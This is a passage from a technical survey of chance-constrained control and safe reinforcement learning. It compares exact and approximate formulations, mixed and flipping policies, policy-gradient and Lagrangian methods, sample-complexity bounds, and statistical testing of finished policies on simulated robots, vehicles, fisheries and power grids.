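Schmid and colleagues compared the two methods on a simulated vehicle that moves at constant speed and can only steer. Its cost was the squared distance from a central point, summed over about 20 steps. They tuned λ separately for each method so that both policies were safe in 90% of runs. The average cost was 7,260 with the flag and 7,580 without it. Since the risks were equal, the difference came from what happened after a violation. Without the flag, every further unsafe step adds another λ to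 the penalty, so the vehicle leaves the forbidden area as fast as it can, whereas with the flag it continues along the lowest-cost route.

In a second layout, the forbidden area covered the states with the lowest costs. At 60% safety, the exact method had a cost of 4,122, compared with 5,822 for the method of Ono and colleagues. The gap was wider at 10% safety, where the costs were 1,522 and 4,113. Tuning the older method to the true risk instead of Boole's bound reduced its cost only to 3,330. Most of the extra cost therefore came from applying the penalty λ repeatedly, which changes the policy, and less came from unused risk.

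The third test was a fishery that had to keep its stock above a critical level for 100 steps with 75% probability. Boole's inequality was so conservative that the approximate problem had no solution, so Schmid and colleagues again tuned λ to the true risk. The exact policy caught 130.13 units of fish, and the policy without the flag caught 121.69. A collapsed stock almost never recovers, so an early collapse adds λ at every remaining step. The policy without the flag therefore fished cautiously until near the end, then fished the stock to collapse.

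These results are consistent with the small losses that Ono and colleagues measured, because they tested δ of at most 10%, while Schmid and colleagues tested 10% to 90%. Ono and colleagues' argument that the gap is of the order of δ² also assumes that violations at different steps are independent. If violations persist, as with the robot that stays in a forbidden zone for ten steps, the gap shrinks only in proportion to δ.

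Penalizing every unsafe step can also make the safest policy impossible to find. In an example by Schmid and colleagues, one policy has a 10% chance of becoming unsafe at the first of three steps and staying unsafe, while another has a 20% chance of becoming unsafe at the last step. With a penalty of λ per unsafe step, the first policy has an expected penalty of 0.3λ and the second 0.2λ. If their other costs are equal, minimizing the expected total cost therefore selects the riskier policy for every positive λ.

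The approximation is good when a crash ends the run, or when δ is small and violations are brief. Otherwise the flag is worth adding, since it requires little extra computation.

### Deliberate failure

The exact optimum can be an undesirable policy that deliberately fails in some runs because failing costs less. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a single decision. Doing nothing costs 0 and is always unsafe, while acting costs 1 and is safe half the time. The required probability of safety is 25%, so δ = 0.75. Always acting gives 50% safety at a cost of 1. The optimal policy acts in half of the runs and does nothing in the rest, which gives exactly 25% safety at an average cost of 0.5.

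This makes sense if violations are reversible and the savings are real, as when a building gets slightly too warm in summer, but not when an aircraft crashes, because the airline doesn't benefit from the unburned fuel. Schmid and colleagues therefore propose leaving the cost of failed runs out of the objective.

Ignoring failed runs and counting all the others would create a new problem, because the controller could then save money by making expensive runs fail. Their optimisation instead chooses a weight a between 0 and 1 for each trajectory, together with the policy:

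minimise E[a × cost] subject to E[a × s] ≥ 1 − δ,

where s is 1 for a safe trajectory and 0 for a failed one. The best weight is 0 for all failed trajectories and also for safe ones whose cost is above a threshold that depends on λ. An expensive safe run then affects neither the objective nor the constraint, so there is nothing to gain from making it fail. Since a is never more than 1, the true probability of safety is still at least 1 − δ.

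In the one-decision example, always acting and giving each safe run a weight of ½ meets the constraint with an objective of 0.25. Acting half the time and giving each safe run a weight of 1 gives the same objective, so solving the new formulation may return either policy, not necessarily the better one. A second optimisation can pick the safest of the tied policies. Schmid and colleagues found no measurable ties in problems with more steps.

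They tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a target within 15 steps without entering a forbidden area. The cost was the sum of its speed settings, and the required safety was 60%. The table gives average costs over 1,000 runs in each of four layouts, with the standard optimum first and the new method second.

| Layout | Safe runs | Failed runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 16.38 / 16.23 | 0.96 / 6.85 | 9.84 / 12.53 |
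| Simple-Slit | 16.23 / 14.31 | 0.68 / 6.75 | 9.46 / 11.39 |
| Zigzag | 13.30 / 12.63 | 0.72 / 6.83 | 8.47 / 10.16 |
| Balls | 9.21 / 7.04 | 0.73 / 4.10 | 5.85 / 5.93 |

With the standard method, failed runs had almost no cost because the robot mostly stayed near its starting point. When it did set out, it took a long, safe route. With the new method, the robot attempted the task in every run and failed only when a shortcut went wrong. This lowered the cost of safe runs by 24% in the "Balls" layout, but by only 1% in "Simple". The cost over all runs rose in every layout, so the standard method is still better if the operator has to pay for the resources that failed runs use.

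The new method takes more computation because a run's weight depends on its total cost, so the state has to include the cost so far. This expanded a grid of 50 × 50 positions to 50 × 50 × 225 states, and computing a policy for each value of λ took 80 to 110 seconds. Reinforcement learning on the same problem took 91 to 132 minutes, and its safe runs had higher costs in three of the four layouts.

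### Choosing between two actions at every step

The mixed policy needs one coin toss before the run. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, prove a related result for policies that toss a coin at every step. Whenever the state is safe, their constraint requires the system to stay safe for the next T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. The policies they consider depend only on the current state, so these policies need no flag. As in MPC, however, the risk over a run much longer than T can be well above δ.

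Let Q(s, a) be the expected total reward for taking action a in state s and following an optimal policy afterwards, and let P(s, a) be the corresponding probability of staying safe for T steps. Some optimal policy chooses between just two actions in each state, a₁ with probability w and a₂ otherwise, where the two actions and w

maximise w Q(s, a₁) + (1 − w) Q(s, a₂)

subject to w P(s, a₁) + (1 − w) P(s, a₂) ≥ 1 − δ.

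The reason is again geometric, but the points are now actions instead of whole policies. The proof requires a closed and bounded set of actions, continuous rewards and dynamics, and zero probability that a trajectory touches the safety boundary without crossing it. If δ = 0, a single action is enough, because both actions would have to be completely safe, so the policy could always take the better one.

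Whether randomising helps depends on the shape of the curve that gives the best reward of a deterministic policy for each permitted level of risk. Where this curve is convex, the straight line between two of its points lies above it, so a mixture of a cautious and a risky policy earns more reward than a deterministic policy with the same risk. Mixing does not increase the reward where the curve is concave.

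In a simulated example, a point had to reach a goal beyond several dangerous regions. At a violation probability of 17%, the best deterministic policy found went around the regions and had a mean reward of 0.87. The randomised policy sometimes cut through the middle and had a mean reward of 1.83. The randomised policy's advantage disappeared at a permitted risk of about 22%, where the deterministic policy could take the middle route every time.

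The theorem doesn't provide an algorithm, because Q and P depend on the optimal policy. For larger problems, Shen and colleagues train several policies under different limits, then use a linear program to choose two of them and a fixed mixing probability. They tested this in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, with two algorithms that limit expected cost. Mixing raised the reward at the same expected cost wherever the reward curve was convex. These tests support the chance-constrained result only indirectly, because neither algorithm uses a chance constraint.

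The linear program averages the rewards and risks of complete runs, which is correct if the controller picks one policy per run, but the published algorithm picks again at every step. If one policy passes an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, switching between them could lead straight into it.

### From the grid to the real system

All the dynamic programming methods above need a finite table. For a continuous system, the designer divides the states into a grid of cells and treats all states in a cell alike, so a policy computed exactly for the grid is only approximate for the system.

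In *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming*, Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2024) replaced bisection with two linear programs, which find the best λ and the optimal policies for it. They also covered tasks with a target, for which the flag takes three values: failed, still under way and target reached. On a coarse grid of 11 × 11 states, the mixed policies met the required levels of 90%, 60% and 25% exactly. In 10,000 simulations of the continuous system, the rates were 86.4%, 55.8% and 23.4%, so all three policies violated their constraints.

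A designer can compensate by requiring more safety on the grid. Schmid and colleagues prove in their 2026 paper that the loss of safety is at most proportional to the number of steps and the size of the cells. But the bound is very loose. With the noise and cell size of their own robot tests, it is far above 1, so it guarantees nothing there, and simulating the continuous system is more informative.

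Smaller cells reduce the error, but their number grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Ayton and Williams (2018), in *Vulcan*, avoid the full table by planning from simulated runs. They derive a limit that the planner can apply to each history of states separately while still guaranteeing the overall chance constraint. In three minutes, their algorithm found a policy for a problem with more than 10¹³ states. In their tests, its solutions averaged a few percent worse than the optimum.

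## Learning a policy from samples and testing it

Dynamic programming requires the transition probabilities, which engineers often don't know. They can still run the system, or a simulator of it, and improve the policy from the results. Policy gradient methods describe the policy by parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and repeatedly adjust θ in the direction that raises the expected reward. To handle a chance constraint, they must also find the direction that raises the probability of a safe run.

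### The gradient of the safety probability

Let G be 1 if a trajectory τ is safe from start to end and 0 otherwise. The probability of safety is a sum over all possible trajectories:

P(safe) = Σ P_θ(τ) G(τ).

The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

∇P(safe) = Σ P_θ(τ) G(τ) ∇log P_θ(τ).

P_θ(τ) is the product of the policy's action probabilities π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) and the system's transition probabilities. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the transition terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on θ. This leaves an expectation that we can estimate without a model, by averaging over runs:

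∇P(safe) = E[ G × Σₜ ∇log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ].

Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues used a gradient of this form in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) for the event that a run's total cost exceeds its budget. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain derived it for unsafe states in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They call their expression the first of its kind, although the budget version already covers unsafe states as a special case.

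The estimate is correct on average but noisy. Every action in a run gets the same weight G, whereas ordinary policy gradients weight each action by the rewards that follow it. A good action therefore earns no credit if a later one causes a crash. The sum also has one random term per step, so its variance grows with the length of the run.

Rare failures make the noise worse. The sum of log-gradients has an expected value of zero, so we can replace G with G − 1 without changing the expectation, and then only failed runs contribute. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a batch of 1,000 runs contains about one failed run. A policy that fails in almost every run is also difficult to improve, because it has almost no safe runs to learn from.

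*Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a longer paper by the same researchers, reduces the noise by weighting each action by the estimated probability of staying safe afterwards. The weight is zero once the run becomes unsafe, but a run that ends in a crash still provides information about the actions before it. The paper proves that the weights vary less, but the proof leaves out the log-gradients that multiply them. In a simulated navigation task with five obstacles and a required safety of 95%, the new version approached the required level faster and varied less between training runs.

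### Comparison with an expected-cost constraint

The usual substitute for a joint chance constraint keeps the expected number of unsafe steps below δ. Chen and colleagues bound how much reward this loses. If V is the best expected reward under the chance constraint and V′ the best under the substitute, then for a run with states at times 0 to T

V′ ≤ V ≤ V′ + λδT/(T + 1),

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier of the substitute.

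The upper bound comes from comparing two limits on the average share of safe steps. The substitute requires a share of at least 1 − δ/(T + 1). Any policy that satisfies the chance constraint has a share of at least 1 − δ, because at least that fraction of its runs is safe at every step. The two limits differ by δT/(T + 1), and loosening the limit gains at most λ reward per unit, so the substitute loses at most λδT/(T + 1) in reward. With δ = 0.05, T = 20 and λ = 10, the loss is at most 0.48. A smaller δ does not guarantee a smaller loss, because λ can rise as the limit tightens. The proof assumes that the policy class can represent every policy that depends on the current state.

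Chen and colleagues also compared the two constraints in simulation on three tasks. In one, a lunar lander had to stay below a speed limit throughout its landing with 95% probability. The other two tasks come from Safety Gym. The figures are averages over ten trained policies.

| Constraint | Lunar lander: safety | PointGoal1: return / safety | CarGoal1: return / safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 14.79 / 80.59% | 17.65 / 79.88% |
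| Expected cost | 89.0% | 5.63 / 89.39% | 7.85 / 89.38% |
| Chance constraint | 95.3% | 6.76 / 94.30% | 14.62 / 99.06% |

The noisier version of the gradient reached only 93.3% on the lander. A policy that met the strict substitute would land safely at least 95% of the time, but the expected-cost policies averaged 89.0%, so on average they did not meet it. Either their limit was looser or training did not enforce it, so the comparison does not measure the loss in the bound. The Safety Gym results use only five evaluations per policy, and in PointGoal1 the difference in return is small compared with the variation between runs.

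The convergence theorem in the same paper guarantees the required safety only on average over the policies that training produces. For example, half of the policies could be safe in 91% of runs and the other half in 99%, and the final policy could belong to either half. The theorem also assumes that each update nearly maximises the objective for the current λ, but each update in the experiments was a single gradient step.

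*Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Paternain, 2024) proposes a compromise between the noisy exact gradient and the conservative substitute. The method gives a bonus of λ at each step if the last N + 1 steps were all safe. With N = 0 this rewards every safe step separately, and with N = T it rewards only a run that was safe throughout. Chen and Paternain report that intermediate values of N gave a better trade-off between reward and safety than either extreme in six simulated robot tasks.

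They also prove that the chance constraint holds if the expected number of windows containing a violation is at most δ. This condition can be very strict because one brief violation can fall into N + 1 overlapping windows. During training, their algorithm instead adjusts λ based on whether complete runs were safe.

### Adjusting the price of a violation

Chow and colleagues add the remaining budget to the state and apply a penalty of λ at the end of any run that exceeds the budget. For a CVaR constraint, the penalty is λ/δ times the amount by which the cost exceeds t, where t is the value-at-risk level in the CVaR formula and the algorithm learns it too. For a fixed λ (and a fixed t in the CVaR case), the problem is an ordinary MDP.

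The algorithm updates the policy quickly and λ slowly, with the ratio of λ's step size to the policy's shrinking to zero. λ barely changes between policy updates, so the policy has time to adapt to its current value. Chow and colleagues prove that the policy converges to a local optimum with probability one, assuming a finite MDP, runs of bounded length and at least one policy that satisfies the constraint with some margin. The result holds in the limit of infinitely many updates and does not bound the risk when training stops.

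In practice, λ often oscillates or overshoots. Peng, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian*, explain this by treating λ as the output of a feedback controller. Let Δ be the shortfall in safety, which is the required probability minus the current one. A penalty method sets

λ = K_P × Δ when Δ is positive, and 0 otherwise.

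This is proportional control. λ falls to zero when the constraint holds, so the policy tends to settle where the constraint is still violated. Suppose λ must be about 4 to keep safety near its required level. With K_P = 80, λ reaches 4 only when safety is 5 percentage points too low. A larger K_P reduces the shortfall, but λ then reacts so strongly to small changes that the policy oscillates.

The Lagrange multiplier method adds up the shortfalls from all past updates, which is integral control. λ keeps rising until the shortfall reaches zero. By then λ may be far too high, which makes the policy over-cautious, and it may take a long time to fall. For example, if the required safety is 99.9% and an early policy is safe in half of its runs, one update adds 0.499 to the sum. Safety cannot exceed 100%, so each later update can subtract at most 0.001, and undoing that one update takes at least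 499 more.

Peng and colleagues combine the two terms:

λ = K_P × Δ + K_I × (sum of past shortfalls), but never below 0.

The first term reacts at once, and the second removes the lasting shortfall. The sum stops growing while Δ is above 20 percentage points and grows at 30% of the normal rate while Δ is between 5 and 20, to prevent overshooting. The method also avoids the noisy gradient by replacing the safe-or-unsafe indicator with a smooth function and differentiating through simulated runs, which requires a differentiable model of the system.

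The test task was a simulated car that had to follow another closely while staying more than 2 metres behind it for 40 steps. The required probability of doing so was 90% in one test and 99.9% in the other. The penalty method missed both levels with each of the two weights tried. The multiplier method roughly met them but oscillated at 90%. The combined method met both and earned more reward than the multiplier method. It reached 99.9% in about 250 iterations, at least five times faster than a version without the model-based gradient.

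The method met the 90% safety requirement only approximately. When Peng and colleagues varied the three tuning parameters, average safety ranged from 88.2% to 91.6%, and it was below 90% in six of the 13 settings. They also ran a real wheeled robot with a policy trained for 99% safety. It avoided a moving obstacle in all five scenarios, but five are far too few to check whether the policy is unsafe at most 1% of the time.

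### Limiting the risk before choosing the policy

Lu and Yi prove a bound on the risk of the policy that their algorithm returns. For a finite MDP and a given policy, they define a table q(s, b, h), which contains the probability of exceeding the budget from state s with remaining budget b at time h. It satisfies

q(s, b, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) q(s′, b′, h + 1),

where the sum runs over next states s′, a is the policy's action and b′ is the budget left after paying its cost. At the final step, q is 1 if the budget has run out and 0 otherwise. Costs count for less the later they occur, by a discount factor γ per step, so the table can stop once the remaining costs are negligible. Rounding costs up and the budget down keeps the number of entries finite and can only increase the calculated risk.

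The transition probabilities P are unknown, so the algorithm samples next states for every state-action pair. From these samples it forms a set of plausible distributions for each pair. It then computes each table entry using the plausible distribution that gives the highest violation probability. If the true distributions lie in their sets, the table never understates the risk.

This holds for all policies at once because the sets describe the system, not any particular policy. The algorithm can therefore use the data to choose the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose pessimistic risk is low enough. Checking policies one by one would require a correction for the number of policies, which can grow exponentially with the number of states.

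Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the total number of samples that suffices is

|S| |A| × [ 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) ],

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With high probability, the policy then satisfies the chance constraint. Its reward is also within ε of the best policy whose risk, calculated with the rounded costs, is at most δ − ρ. Halving the safety margin ρ quadruples the second term. Since ρ cannot exceed δ, 1/ρ² is at least a million when δ = 0.001. Lu and Yi prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors.

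The result has demanding assumptions. The learner must be able to sample from any state and action, which usually requires a simulator. Each action can lead to only a few possible next states, and their maximum number must be known. Lu and Yi also assume a planning oracle, a solver that finds the best policy among those that pass the pessimistic test. Exact planning of this kind is NP-hard, so the bound limits the number of samples but not the computing time.

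The algorithm was tested on a battery in a simulated 14-node power grid. The policy set when the battery charged and discharged, and the total overload of the power lines could exceed its limit with probability at most δ = 0.15. With 5,000 samples per state-action pair, the algorithm found the best deterministic policy, which had a return of 4.46376, in all 60 trials. With fewer samples, it produced more cautious policies or, occasionally, none.

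The comparison method replaced the chance constraint with a limit on the expected overload of δ times the budget, which follows from Markov's inequality. Even with the true transition probabilities, its best return was 0.00851 (about 0.2%) lower, and more data cannot close this gap. Its larger disadvantage was that it needed more data. It returned no policy at any tested size up to 10,000 samples per pair.

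### Testing a finished policy

Lu and Yi's second algorithm uses policy gradients and does not estimate the transition probabilities. It tests its final policy on fresh trajectories and reports "unresolved" if the policy does not pass. This kind of test works for any policy, however it was trained.

The simplest test is to fix the policy, run it n times independently and pass it if no run violates the constraints. A policy with a violation probability above δ passes with probability less than (1 − δ)ⁿ. For δ = 1%, this falls below 5% at n = 299, so 299 runs without a violation show with 95% confidence that the violation probability is at most 1%. Showing that it is at most 0.1% with the same confidence takes 2,995 runs without a violation.

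The 1% refers to how often the policy fails and the 95% to how reliable the test is. Raising the confidence to 99% while keeping δ at 1% takes 459 runs, about one and a half times as many. Dividing δ by ten takes ten times as many runs.

A safe policy can fail this test. A policy with a true risk of 0.5% has a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure, and one with a risk of exactly 1% has a 5% chance. Optimisation tends to use up the permitted risk, so training should use a stricter risk limit than the test. The engineer can also permit some failures if the test includes more runs. For δ = 1%, a test that permits one failure needs 473 runs. The engineer must fix the number of runs and permitted failures in advance, because adding runs after each failure until the policy passes would make the true confidence lower than stated.

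Reusing the training runs also invalidates the test, because the algorithm has adjusted the policy to do well on them. Testing many policies and keeping one that passes invalidates it too. If 20 policies each have a true risk of 1% and are tested separately on 299 runs each, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The engineer can choose a policy first and then test it on new runs, or make each test stricter. By Boole's inequality, testing each policy on 597 runs keeps the chance of passing any of 20 unsafe policies below 5%.

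Tests in a simulator only support claims about the simulator. Peng and colleagues, for example, chose the size of the random errors in their robot model from experience instead of estimating it, so even millions of simulated runs would not establish the real robot's failure rate. Tests on the real system have a similar problem if their conditions differ from those in use. The tests must also be independent. Drone flights on the same afternoon share the same weather, so 299 flights on a calm afternoon provide little evidence about how the drone performs on windy days.

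### Violations during training

A policy that passes the test may have failed many times while it was learning. In the navigation task of Chen and colleagues, λ started at zero, so at first nothing discouraged the agent from hitting obstacles. Even if the policy had met the 95% requirement from the beginning, about 12,500 of the 250,000 training episodes would have been unsafe. These failures do no harm in a simulator, but a system that learns in the real world needs protection during training as well, such as the MPC safety guide of Pfrommer and colleagues.
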